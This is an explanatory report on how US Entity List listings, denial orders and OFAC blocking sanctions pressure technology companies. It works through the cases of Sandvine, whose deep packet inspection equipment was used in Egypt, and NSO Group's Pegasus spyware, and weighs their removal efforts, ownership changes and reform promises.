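# Can Blacklisting Change a Technology Company? Entity Listings, Sanctions and AI Firms

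## What is a trade designation, and how can it change a company?

A trade designation is a government act that names a company or person and restricts dealings with them. Most of the restrictions apply to those who deal with the named firm. The firm can often keep making and selling its products, but its suppliers, and sometimes its banks and customers, need permission to deal with it or are barred from doing so.

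The United States has three main instruments of this kind. The Entity List controls what a foreign firm may receive from American suppliers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, keeps that list. It also issues denial orders, which bar a named party from all trade in US-controlled goods. The Treasury imposes blocking sanctions, which freeze a party's assets and bar US persons from dealing with it. Some firms that came under these measures later changed owners, sold businesses, replaced managers or left markets, and a few were released from the measures. One has to know what each measure cuts off and how a firm can be released from it to judge whether the measures caused those changes, and whether they could do the same to companies that build AI or rent out the computers it runs on.

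### An Entity List case from start to finish

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about foreign parties that might divert goods to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). A rule from BIS (2008) extended the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, whether or not it involved American goods. A firm could then be listed for what it sold and to whom, as well as for what it bought.

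A case begins when an agency on the End-User Review Committee proposes adding a party to the list. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the party has been involved in activities contrary to US interests, is now, or poses a significant risk of becoming so. The regulation's examples include supporting terrorism, certain arms transfers, obstructing US checks on where goods ended up, and conduct that risks breaching the export rules. Foreign policy interests expressly include human rights. US persons cannot be added to the list.

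A firm can be listed without having broken any law, and even for a risk outside its control, as when its home government keeps blocking inspections. In November 2026, for example, BIS added Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out that BIS did not assert that any diversion had taken place.

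The committee votes within 30 days of receiving a proposal, unless its members all agree to wait. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a firm and a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. Decisions above the committee do not have to be unanimous. One department's objection therefore blocks a removal at the committee, but it can be overruled if another department appeals, which few foreign companies can count on.

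The same committee also decides which foreign customers should get easier treatment as "validated end-users". BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant that status but only a majority to remove it, the reverse of the voting rule for listings. Both rules make it easier for the government to tighten restrictions than to loosen them.

Once BIS publishes a listing, nobody may send the firm the items named in its entry without a license. Some entries cover only certain items, while the widest cover everything "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), which includes goods, software and technology from the United States and, in some cases, foreign-made products. The requirement applies whether the listed firm is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the final user. BIS also withdraws almost all of the standing exceptions that let exporters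 ship many goods to unlisted parties without applying for a license.

An exporter can still apply for a license, but most entries carry a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses applications unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve them. Megaspeed's entry has both this presumption and the widest scope.

A listing also has limits. It does not freeze assets. BIS has no jurisdiction over imports, so American companies may still buy from a listed firm, and the rules do not forbid bank transfers as such. Nor does a listing automatically cover a firm's separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS tried to close that gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which covered companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it has suspended the rule through January 10, 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

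To get off the list, a firm writes to the committee's chair, in English, with reasons and supporting documents. BIS first reviews every request internally, which can take more than 30 days, and the committee then has 30 days from when it receives the request. The restrictions stay in force until the committee has agreed and BIS has published the removal. BIS may release a firm that has stopped the conduct at issue and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. It isn't required to release a firm that meets this test, and the firm can't challenge a refusal through BIS's ordinary appeals process. The committee also reviews the list on its own initiative, so a firm can in principle be removed without asking.

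### Denial orders and blocking sanctions

A denial order restricts the same trade as the Entity List and much more. Its standard terms, in BIS's *Part 764*, forbid the named party to take part "in any way" in a transaction involving controlled items exported from the United States. It may not order, receive, use, sell or finance them, or benefit from a deal in them. No one else may supply the party with such items, help it acquire them, or buy from it those that have left the United States. Nor may anyone install, maintain, repair or test the American equipment it already has. That last ban matters a great deal to a manufacturer, which loses both the machines it had on order and support for those already on its factory floor.

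BIS can issue a denial order as a penalty for a violation, after a criminal conviction, or in an emergency. Orders that follow a conviction can last up to ten years and tend to involve small operators. Global Sanctions' *US issues 10 export denial orders following export control convictions* (2025) described orders against nine people and one entity, most of them convicted of illegally exporting firearms and ammunition.

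Emergency orders work faster. Under eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, a Commerce official can issue one without a hearing if BIS shows that a violation is "imminent", which the regulation defines to include violations that are only likely. The order lasts up to 180 days, and the official can renew it more than once, for up to a year at a time if the apparent violations form a pattern. One accepted reason for an order is to give companies in the United States and abroad notice to stop dealing with the party in American goods. BIS can also suspend all or part of an ordinary denial period and attach conditions of probation. A suspended order has little immediate effect on the firm, but remains a threat afterward.

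Blocking sanctions restrict much more than exports. When the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) puts a party on the Specially Designated Nationals list, US persons must immediately freeze any of its property they hold. The party keeps legal title, according to OFAC's *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)*, but the property may not be transferred, withdrawn or otherwise dealt in. The same freeze applies to any company at least half owned by blocked parties, even if the company itself is not named. OFAC also has narrower measures that prohibit only specific types of transactions with a listed party.

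The removal process is also different for sanctions. According to OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* to delisting petitions, a party can argue that the sanction never had a sufficient basis or that circumstances have since changed. For a company, the second argument usually means restructuring. Under the governing regulation, quoted in the law firm Steptoe's *OFAC Removes Secondary Sanctions on COSCO Division Targeted for Iran Oil Imports*, petitioners can propose steps "such as corporate reorganization" or the resignation of particular people. OFAC cautions that proposing a change is no substitute for making it. The annotated regulation *OFAC RPPR 31 CFR 501.807* lists several written "terms of removal" agreements, including one with the Russian energy and metals group EN+ and its aluminum company Rusal. The Entity List rules do not set out a comparable agreement.

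### How the pressure reaches a firm

An entity listing legally binds only those who ship controlled items, but it can also affect a firm through its suppliers, banks, lenders and customers. All of them have reasons to withdraw further than the law requires.

Suppliers come first because the law applies to them directly. An American chipmaker with a listed customer has to apply for a license, wait, and expect a refusal, so it is easier to close the account. Even when a supplier's goods need no license, BIS considers transactions "of any nature" with a listed party to carry a red flag, a warning sign that calls for extra checks. It also applies the label to a company that shares an address with a listed firm, to a near match in names, and even to a job applicant who once worked at a listed university. Its guidance on the Affiliates Rule, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify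 Affiliates Rule* summarized, extended the label to companies that have a listed party as a significant minority owner or share board members with one. None of these dealings is illegal in itself, but each now takes someone in a compliance department an afternoon or a week to check.

The problem is worse for banks. They may process a listed firm's payments, but anyone who knowingly finances or services an item shipped in violation of the rules also violates them. Under BIS's Part 764, a willful offender risks a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A bank earns only a small fee on a transfer, and turning the customer away is cheaper than checking whether the payment involves a controlled item. Lenders also worry that a borrower cut off from essential parts may not be able to repay. Customers may lawfully buy from a listed firm, though BIS advises them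 to check that any American items they buy reached the firm with authorization. A telephone company or a data center will also want to know who will supply spare parts and updates in five years.

This caution can set in before any listing. In 2024 BIS sent American companies private letters naming Chinese suppliers that it was worried about but had not yet formally restricted. That August it added 123 entries to the Entity List, and nearly a quarter of them were suppliers named in the letters, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds Over 100 to Entity List* (2024). A trade adviser named Pearce, quoted by Torres Trade Law, would tell clients to apply for a license before doing business with any company named in such a letter. A careful client would have good reason to follow that advice, but it is one adviser's view and doesn't show how many firms act this way.

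When businesses cut more ties with a designated company than the rules require, they strengthen the designation without further effort by the government. They also make it harder to reverse. Removal from the Entity List lifts only the extra license requirement, and no official can order a bank to take back a customer it has dropped, so removal may undo only part of the harm.

### Five outcomes

A firm under this pressure can end up in several places, and they differ in how much of its conduct has changed.

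Officials like to publicize cases in which a company reforms in return for removal from the list. BIS removed the Canadian network-equipment maker Sandvine in October 2024, after the company had replaced its leadership and begun leaving dozens of countries. In the BIS press release *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), a senior official cited the case as an example of the list's power to "shape corporate behavior". That claim deserves some skepticism because the agency was describing its own success.

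A company can also change owners while its business stays much the same. Blocking sanctions encourage this because they extend to companies based on who owns them. If a blocked shareholder's stake in a company falls below half through a sale wholly outside the United States, the company is automatically unblocked, without a petition. Such a sale can end a real tie to a sanctioned owner, or it can change the owner only on paper. OFAC watches for sales that are only on paper and tells parties to coordinate divestments with it in advance, since the transfer itself could trigger further sanctions.

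A narrower step is for the firm to sell only the division that led to the designation, or the one that can't survive without American parts. The firm's own conduct may then improve only because another company now runs that division, so the buyer's conduct matters as much as the seller's.

Some firms give up on getting off the list and instead replace American components with domestic ones, or look for customers who don't care about the listing. This too can be a deep and lasting restructuring, but it works against the designating government's aim if that aim was to change the firm's behavior. It also weakens the government's future leverage over the firm.

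The last outcome is reconstitution, in which the restricted business continues under a new name, company or country. In October 2024 BIS listed nine entities in Pakistan as front companies and procurement agents for the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, which had been on the list since 2014, according to BIS's *Commerce Adds 26 Entities to the Entity List* (2024). By BIS's account, the organization was still buying after ten years on the list. In the same action BIS removed a Chinese company, Hefei Bitland, because it had dissolved. It is hard to tell from the list alone whether a dissolved company's business has ended or continued in another form.

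### Why the threat needs a promise

Not every designation aims to change the firm. When the government designates a supplier to a missile program, it may simply want to keep parts out of the supplier's hands, so it hardly matters whether the supplier expects to be removed from the list. Coercion, however, works only if the firm expects its situation to improve when it complies. OFAC accepts this on its page for reconsideration requests, where it attributes the effectiveness of its sanctions partly to its "willingness to remove persons from those lists" and names changed behavior as the ultimate goal.

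A small example, purely an illustration, makes the condition exact. Suppose a firm is worth 40 if it stays listed and does not reform, 60 if it reforms and wins release, and 20 if it reforms but stays listed all the same. The last figure is the lowest because the firm has given up customers or business lines and received nothing for them. Let *p* be the probability of release, as the firm sees it, if it reforms. Reform then pays when

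60*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 40,

which simplifies to *p* > ½. The firm must think release more likely than not.

The threshold depends on the firm's alternatives. If the firm finds other suppliers and its value while listed and unreformed rises from 40 to 50, *p* has to exceed ¾. If that value rises to 60, no promise of release will persuade the firm to reform, because even certain release would leave it no better off. Heavier pressure lowers the threshold. If the value falls to 30, a one-in-four chance of release is enough. A firm that expects to be released without reforming, perhaps as part of a diplomatic bargain, also has less reason to reform, because waiting is worth more to it.

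The committee's voting rule affects *p*, and requiring unanimity can make reform worth less to a firm than doing nothing, even when each agency would probably favor release. Suppose, again only for illustration, that four agencies vote independently and each has an 80 percent chance of favoring the reformed firm's release. The chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. On the figures above, reform is then worth about 36 to the firm, compared with 40 for doing nothing. If three votes out of four sufficed, the chance of release would be about 82 percent and reform would be worth about 53. Real agencies talk to each other and can appeal to higher levels, so their votes are not independent and the true gap is probably smaller.

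The unanimity rule has some merit because it lets one department block a release it knows to be a mistake, and it shows firms that cosmetic changes won't get them off the list. But a majority can put a backsliding firm straight back on the list, which also protects the government against mistakes and ought to make a trial release less risky than it looks. Releasing a firm in stages, by narrowing its entry as it reforms, would also lower the stakes for both sides, but changing an entry requires the same unanimous vote as removing it.

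## How did Sandvine get off the Entity List?

Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, spent just under eight months on the Entity List in 2024. During that time, its lenders took it over from a private equity firm and it committed to leaving 56 countries. BIS then removed it from the list. It is the clearest case of a technology company reforming in return for removal. Sandvine entered insolvency proceedings soon afterward, so court filings show what the listing and the reforms cost.

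### The equipment and its use in Egypt

Sandvine's main product was equipment for deep packet inspection. Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying an address and some content. An ordinary router reads the address and passes the packet on. Deep packet inspection equipment examines more of the packet, or the pattern of many packets, to identify the website or application they belong to. The operator can then slow, block or redirect them. Telecommunications companies use the equipment to manage traffic and filter out spam and viruses, but a government can use it to cut off a news site or messaging app for a whole country. Encryption gives only partial protection. According to Bloomberg News' *Francisco Partners* (2021), Sandvine's equipment could detect WhatsApp messages but not read them. The company's chief technology officer told staff in a newsletter that it could "show who's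 talking to who, for how long."

For most of its history, Sandvine sold only to private companies. Its co-founder Don Bowman told Bloomberg that it had turned away a partly state-owned Turkish telecommunications company that wanted help spying on email. That changed after 2017, when the San Francisco private equity firm Francisco Partners bought Sandvine, merged it with a competitor, Procera Networks, and replaced its executives. From 2018 to 2020, the company agreed to government deals worth more than $100 million in countries including Algeria, Belarus, Egypt, Eritrea and Uzbekistan.

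Researchers had been finding the equipment in Egypt for years before BIS acted. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that tracks digital surveillance, scanned the internet for such devices and found some at the edge of Telecom Egypt's network. Its report *Bad Traffic* (2018) concluded that someone was apparently using them to hijack Egyptians' unencrypted web connections in bulk and earn money from advertising and cryptocurrency mining. In 2020 the Egyptian news site Al Manassa and Qurium, a Swedish digital rights organization, investigated why readers couldn't reach the site. They traced the blocking to Sandvine equipment at Telecom Egypt and Orange (Al Manassa, 2026). Citizen Lab (2023) later told Sandvine that it had traced an "injection", in which a device inserts its own traffic into a user's connection, to a link between Telecom Egypt and Vodafone Egypt. It attributed the injection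 to Sandvine's PacketLogic devices because of how the injector behaved.

Publicity had little effect on the company. Its largest concession was to cancel its Belarus contract in 2020, after Bloomberg revealed that Belarus had used Sandvine's equipment to shut down parts of the internet during protests over a disputed election. Sandvine asked for the equipment back, but Belarus refused, and the equipment kept filtering traffic at two data centers in Minsk. Sandvine continued to sell to other governments.

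### From listing to release

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sandvine to the Entity List on February 27, 2024, for supplying deep packet inspection technology to the Egyptian government, which used it to block news and target political actors and human rights activists. The entry covered the company's addresses in Canada, India, Japan, Malaysia, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. According to BIS's *Additions of Entities, Revisions of Entries, and Removal of an Entity* (2024), the listing required a license for all items subject to U.S. export regulations, and applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS objected to what Sandvine sold and to whom, and did not accuse it of diverting American goods.

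Within two months, Salesforce, Microsoft, Zoom, Dell and Intel had cut ties, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2024). Losing Zoom and Salesforce inconvenienced staff, who used them for daily calls and sales planning. Losing Dell and Intel was much worse, because many Sandvine products contained their components. By August, Sandvine was struggling to build new equipment and had a stockpile in the United States that it could neither export nor install, according to Gallagher's *Human rights risks amplify financial fallout for surveillance tech firm Sandvine* (2024). Some American customers refused to talk to the company for fear of violating sanctions, although they could still lawfully buy from it. Sandvine laid off staff, possibly hundreds.

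Sandvine also had about US$450 million of debt due in 2025, The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that August. It was in a poor position to refinance that much when it couldn't build its product, and over the summer its lenders took control from Francisco Partners. Sandvine's *New ownership group commits new financing* (2024) describes the lenders as "leading US investment firms" and says they had agreed to reduce the company's debt and put in new capital.

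The new owners appointed a new board, and in September Sandvine published its reforms. Its successor, AppLogic Networks, still has them on its website. The main reform was to leave every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2023 Democracy Index classed as non-democratic. Sandvine had already left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more. It would stop serving the Egyptian government on March 31, 2025, and other customers in Egypt and the remaining countries on December 31, 2025. The chief executive would step down. A Business Ethics Committee would review sales, and a human rights subcommittee of the board would oversee the new controls with help from a senior adviser. The company would give 1 percent of future profits to groups that protect digital rights, and it would change its name. It also admitted that governments had misused its products and that its response to earlier reports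 had been "insufficient".

Sandvine worked out these commitments in consultation with the Commerce and State Departments. It had hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to identify changes to its business and governance and to make its case to officials. Paul, Weiss called removal "extremely rare" in *Sandvine Removed From Commerce Department's Entity List* and credited more than two dozen lawyers, including restructuring and tax specialists. Few listed companies can afford that kind of help. The consultation probably mattered more than the lawyers' arguments, because it let Sandvine find out what officials wanted before it gave up the revenue.

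The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the removal on October 21, 2024, and it took legal effect two days later. The published rule, *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024), contains no conditions and cites only the information submitted with the removal request and the committee's review of it. In the press release, however, BIS wrote that Commerce and State would "closely monitor" how Sandvine carried out its commitments.

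Sandvine was still operating in Egypt when BIS removed it from the Entity List. It planned to keep serving the Egyptian government, the customer whose business had led to the listing, for another five months.

### What it cost

Sandvine obtained creditor protection in Ontario on November 7, seventeen days after BIS announced its removal from the Entity List. It then had about 500 employees and contractors. *Sandvine Corporation et al., CCAA* (Kovacevic, 2024), a summary of the filing, reports that about 45 percent of Sandvine's 2023 revenue came from countries it had left or was leaving. *Sandvine files for bankruptcy protection after U.S. blacklist sinks revenue* (McIntyre, 2024) reports that the company expected revenue to fall to half its 2023 level and still owed $431.8 million in secured debt.

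How much of that fall came from the listing and how much from the reforms is hard to separate. The markets Sandvine gave up account for a similar share of revenue, but it was still serving 24 of those countries when it filed, and it had also lost American customers whom nobody had asked it to give up. Sandvine (2024) attributed the insolvency to disruption from the listing. Its debts must have contributed too. Francisco Partners' 2017 deal valued the business at $444 million, and by 2024 the company owed more than US$500 million. A firm with less debt might have survived the listing without going to court, or held out longer against reform.

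The lenders had planned a restructuring before BIS removed Sandvine from the Entity List. By October 2, more than 97 percent of them by value or number had signed an agreement to exchange old debt for shares and lend US$45 million in new money. They had already written off about US$92 million when they took control, and they now gave up most of their remaining claims in return for owning a smaller business. Other buyers had until mid-December to make a better offer. The Ontario court approved a sale to newly formed companies on January 30, 2025 (Sandvine, 2025), and the business re-emerged on March 3 as AppLogic Networks, with Mark Driedger as chief executive.

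Removal from the list therefore did not restore what Sandvine had lost. Another listed company considering the same bargain would notice that Sandvine complied, was removed and still needed protection from its creditors. But the business survived, and it might not have if it had stayed on the list without Dell and Intel parts. In terms of the previous section's example, holding out had become worth so little that even a modest chance of removal justified reform.

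### Did BIS release the company too soon?

Like Commerce, the State Department saw the case as a success for the list, and one of its officials said that "these tools work in driving reform". The order of events supports that claim. Six years of research and press coverage, street protests and a senator's questions had led to one canceled contract in Belarus, while eight months on the list led to new owners, a new board and a plan to give up nearly half of the company's revenue. Even the critics accept this part of the claim. Access Now, a digital rights group that had campaigned against Sandvine, agreed in *Proceed with caution* (2024) that the reforms demonstrated the effect of targeted sanctions.

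Access Now objected to the timing of Sandvine's removal, arguing that changes to the list "should not be based on promises made in a press release". It asked for public criteria for removal, a probation period with published reports, and relisting if the company failed to comply. Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert, made a similar point in the lab's *Empty Promises* (2024), saying that he could still see Sandvine installations in "a number of very problematic countries" and expected them to remain there for a while.

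Releasing Sandvine early was defensible because it was running out of money and needed American parts to serve the customers it was supposed to keep. If BIS had waited until the last exit in December 2025, there might have been no company left to reform. But early release shifted the risk from the firm to the government, because once Sandvine could buy components again, officials had less to withhold if it missed a deadline. They could still threaten to relist it, which would have taken only a majority vote. A probation period would have made that threat more explicit while placing little burden on a company that meant to comply.

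Some of the promises are also stronger evidence of change than others. Leaving a country costs money, and outsiders can at least partly check that it has happened. An ethics committee is much weaker evidence. BIS described Sandvine's as "newly created", but *Joint letter to Sandvine on announced reforms* (2024), from Access Now, Amnesty International and others, points out that the chief executive had claimed in February 2018 that the company already had a committee with the same name. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the old committee rarely vetoed a sale, and that in early 2018 executives had excluded questions of internet censorship from its reviews. Francisco Partners replied that ethics committees at its companies had blocked more than $100 million in lawful sales. Even if that is right, the old committee did not keep the equipment out of Belarus or Egypt, and the new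 one deserves little credit until it has turned down business that the company wanted.

### Who checks the promises?

In January 2026, AppLogic Networks announced that Sandvine Corporation had finished leaving "over 20 non-democracies" on December 31, 2025. AppLogic presents itself as a separate company from Sandvine Corporation, which remained in insolvency proceedings. In late January 2026, the court was still extending Sandvine Corporation's protection from creditors, according to the docket kept by KSV Advisory, the court-appointed monitor. AppLogic seems to have taken over the business that would continue, while Sandvine Corporation kept the unwanted contracts until they expired.

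Eleven organizations, including Access Now, Al Manassa and the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), were not satisfied. In an open letter of February 12, 2026, which CPJ published as *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), they asked for documents proving the exit from Egypt, an account of any equipment left there, and remedies for the people harmed. They noted that Egypt was still blocking at least 630 websites.

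That number doesn't show that Sandvine broke its promise, because other companies' equipment may be doing the blocking. The letter's main recent example is also weak evidence, because Egypt blocked the news site Zawia3 on February 20, 2025, before Sandvine was due to stop serving the Egyptian government. The example better supports the complaint about timing, since Egypt was still blocking more news sites four months after BIS took Sandvine, which supplied Egypt with filtering equipment, off the Entity List.

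AppLogic Networks (2026) replied on February 20 that Sandvine had left its Egyptian government customers by March 31, 2025, and the rest by the end of the year. It wrote that neither company did business in Egypt or owned hardware there. This does not resolve the signatories' concern, because equipment that Sandvine sold belongs to the customer, and the Belarusian case showed that a customer can keep using it after the seller has gone. AppLogic also wrote that blocking and redirection are features that need a license, which suggests a possible way to switch them off, but it did not say whether anyone had disabled them in Egypt.

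The two sides even disagree about who refused to meet. According to the letter, AppLogic canceled a discussion with Egyptian groups at the last minute, citing staff safety. AppLogic wrote that Access Now had canceled an October 2025 meeting with one of the signatories. The company also reported making its first donation, to a global organization it did not name. Its donation formula is 1 percent of annual profits or $25,000, whichever is larger, so a company just out of insolvency may owe very little.

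AppLogic's reply refers to "periodic reports to the U.S. Government" on whether Sandvine has kept its commitments. The company did not enclose the reports, and outsiders can't tell how officials check them. The promise to monitor Sandvine closely also came three months before a change of administration. The court's monitor supervises the insolvency and has no mandate to inspect networks in Cairo. AppLogic also cites its observer status at the Global Network Initiative, a forum of companies, investors, academics and rights groups, but that status is not an audit. It lasts a year and lets a company learn how the forum's principles work in practice, according to *GNI Welcomes New Observer Member* (2025).

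The best independent check may be the kind of network measurement that first exposed Sandvine, since Citizen Lab found the devices without the company's cooperation. AppLogic says it now makes functions such as redirection identifiable in network traffic wherever possible, which should help researchers if it applies to equipment already in use. But outside groups need time and money to do this research, and Sandvine made their work harder by not publishing a full list of the countries it was leaving. When it announced the 56 exits, it named only Egypt, according to a report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sandvine to withdraw from 56 countries following U.S. sanctions* (2024).

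Relisting might also be complicated, because AppLogic describes itself as based in the United States, which would mean BIS could not list the company itself. BIS could still list any foreign subsidiaries, and the business has an office in Waterloo, Ontario, but the threat to the new parent company may be weaker than the one that led Sandvine to change.

### Why Sandvine gave way

The listing worked quickly because Sandvine depended on American suppliers for parts it could not soon replace, and because its owners were financial investors. Neither Francisco Partners nor the lenders that succeeded it had a political reason to keep Egypt as a customer, and the lenders could recover their money only if Sandvine could again buy components and sell to large telecommunications companies. They were also American firms, within easy reach of the officials who had to agree to remove Sandvine from the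 list. A state-owned company, or one whose founder refused to sell, would not have changed owners in six months.

Sandvine also had a large business in the countries where it continued to operate. Customers there had supplied about 55 percent of its 2023 revenue, and they bought much the same product for ordinary network management. Sandvine could therefore drop the customers that BIS objected to without giving up its technology. NSO Group, the Israeli spyware maker that Francisco Partners once owned, sells governments a tool for hacking into phones and had no comparable civilian business.

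## Did blacklisting change the spyware makers or only their owners?

NSO Group has spent about five years on the Entity List, compared with Sandvine's eight months. During those five years, its lenders transferred it to one of its founders, American investors bought control, and a former US ambassador became its chairman, but it still makes Pegasus, software that breaks into phones.

Pegasus lets a government read and listen to a target's communications. Some attacks are "zero-click", meaning the spyware installs without the target opening or tapping anything. Governments reportedly pay $3 million to $30 million for Pegasus, according to SiliconANGLE's *US investor consortium buys controlling stake in spyware developer NSO Group* (2025).

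### The listing and the debt

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added NSO to the Entity List in November 2021, along with Candiru, another Israeli spyware maker, and one company each from Russia and Singapore. *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), which announced the listings, accused NSO and Candiru of supplying spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. It also said such tools had helped authoritarian governments silence dissidents abroad. The entries for NSO and Candiru, like Sandvine's later one, covered all items subject to US export regulations, with a presumption that license applications would be denied.

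BIS objected to what NSO sold and what its customers did with it, not to who owned the company. A reform would meet this objection only if it changed who can buy Pegasus, what the software can do, or how NSO deals with customers who misuse it.

NSO was already deep in debt before the listing. Francisco Partners had bought the company in 2014, and two of the founders bought it back in 2019 with help from another private equity firm. Lenders provided roughly $500 million for the buyback, according to *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. The company then lost money for years after the listing.

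How the listing hurt NSO is less obvious than how it hurt Sandvine, because a spyware maker sells code and doesn't have to stop production when Dell or Intel withholds a part. NSO still needs computers and commercial software, but more of the harm probably came from customers and financiers who did not want to be associated with a blacklisted company. The Intercept (2023) described the listing as an "existential threat" to NSO.

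After a restructuring, NSO's lenders put Omri Lavie, one of the company's founders, back in charge by transferring ownership to him. He held the shares through a wholly owned Luxembourg holding company from March 2023. Sandvine's lenders, by contrast, kept their company and left the markets that Washington objected to.

Lavie seems to have steadied NSO. People familiar with the company told Calcalist that it had moved from losses to near balance and even a slight profit. That may overstate the recovery, since SiliconANGLE reported that internal documents from a lawsuit showed a loss of about $12 million in 2024. Either way, NSO had found a way to survive while blacklisted, which gave it less reason to give up customers to get off the list.

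### New owners and an old campaign

Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, joined the holding company's board soon after Lavie took over. He tried and failed to buy NSO in June 2023, and resigned two months later. In October 2025 he led a group of American investors that bought the company. Calcalist valued the deal at several tens of millions of dollars and expected it to free the company of its debt and end Lavie's involvement. At that price, the lenders could have recovered only a small part of their $500 million.

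NSO confirmed that Americans had acquired a controlling interest but did not name them. Its spokesperson, quoted in heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*, stressed that the headquarters and core operations would stay in Israel and that the Israeli Ministry of Defense would continue to regulate the company. The statement was presumably meant to reassure Israel, which had to approve the sale. Keeping the operations in place also meant that the same people would go on making the same product.

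The new owners chose David Friedman, the U.S. ambassador to Israel in Donald Trump's first term, as chairman, and the chief executive, Yaron Shohat, stepped down. Calcalist's *NSO appoints former U.S. ambassador David Friedman as chairman amid investor takeover* reported that the acquisition was expected to help get NSO delisted. Friedman planned to use his ties to the Trump administration to improve the company's reputation, according to The Citizen Lab's *John Scott-Railton on New NSO Group Ownership* (2025).

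NSO had been campaigning for removal long before Simonds bought it. The Intercept reported that it spent $1.5 million on lobbying in 2022, more than the Israeli government did, and concentrated on Republicans. In January 2023 Shohat spent three days in Washington presenting Pegasus as a tool against terrorism and crime, although the company planned no meetings with Biden administration officials, according to Axios' *Spyware company NSO Group tries to makes its case in Washington* (2023). A year later, NSO's lawyers met a congressional staff member and followed up with the company's 2023 transparency report, according to an email from one of them (Dickinson, 2024). In May 2025 NSO tried again through a lobbying firm with ties to the Trump administration.

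None of this had got NSO off the Entity List by June 2026, when WhatsApp (2026) urged the government to keep the restrictions "firmly in place". There was still no public sign of a removal by early December, so the change of owners had not been enough, at least in its first year.

### What WhatsApp's lawsuit did

Besides the listing, NSO was under pressure from a lawsuit. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued the company in 2019 over an attack that used a flaw in the app to deliver spyware to about 1,400 users. According to SecurityWeek, a judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the award to a small fraction of that amount but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users.

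Lavie took over NSO 21 months before the court found the company liable, so the judgment cannot explain that change of owner. The prospect of losing may have worried the lenders, but the listing and the debt are better explanations. The American purchase is harder to attribute to a single cause, because when news of it broke on October 10, 2025, NSO still faced the full $167 million award, which Hamilton reduced a week later. The low price probably reflected that risk as well as the listing.

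The lawsuit restricted NSO's conduct more directly than the listing, which leaves NSO free to sell Pegasus to any government that Israel allows. The injunction prohibits certain conduct by NSO itself and remains in force if the company is sold. NSO argued that an injunction would put its "entire enterprise at risk" and could force it out of business, CyberScoop reported. NSO has appealed, and in May 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists joined ten other groups in asking the appeals court to keep the order in place (CPJ (2026)).

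But the order protects only one service. As WhatsApp pointed out, NSO's chief executive confirmed in court that the company looks for other ways into a phone, including through browsers and operating systems. The order has also proved difficult to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO-linked attackers had tried to trick people into clicking on malicious links. There were fewer than ten alleged targets, mainly in Jordan and Lebanon, according to Jungco (2026), in *Meta*.

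Hamilton refused in October to hold the spyware maker in contempt. WhatsApp had relied on the testimony of one Meta investigator and withheld much of the detail, and she found that it had not supplied "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). The allegation remains unproved, but it could still matter to BIS, which needs only "reasonable cause" to list a company and doesn't have to show its evidence in open court. A listing is therefore easier to maintain than an injunction, but it also gives an innocent company less protection.

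### Has NSO's conduct changed?

In a transparency report on January 7, 2026, NSO promised to respect human rights and to require its customers to do the same. It also highlighted its part in the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort led by France and Britain to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools. Civil society groups objected that spyware makers were using the process to clean up their reputations, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*.

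TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* (2026) found no concrete evidence in the transparency report for either promise. When the reporter asked NSO for figures, the company did not supply them by the deadline. John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, told TechCrunch that he had expected numbers and that "nothing in this document allows outsiders to verify NSO's claims".

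NSO could publish figures that would help, such as how many governments it supplies, how many complaints of misuse it investigated in a year, and how many customers it cut off as a result. It could also name the countries to which it will no longer sell. Some of this may be secret under its contracts or Israeli law, but an independent auditor could see it in confidence and publish a conclusion.

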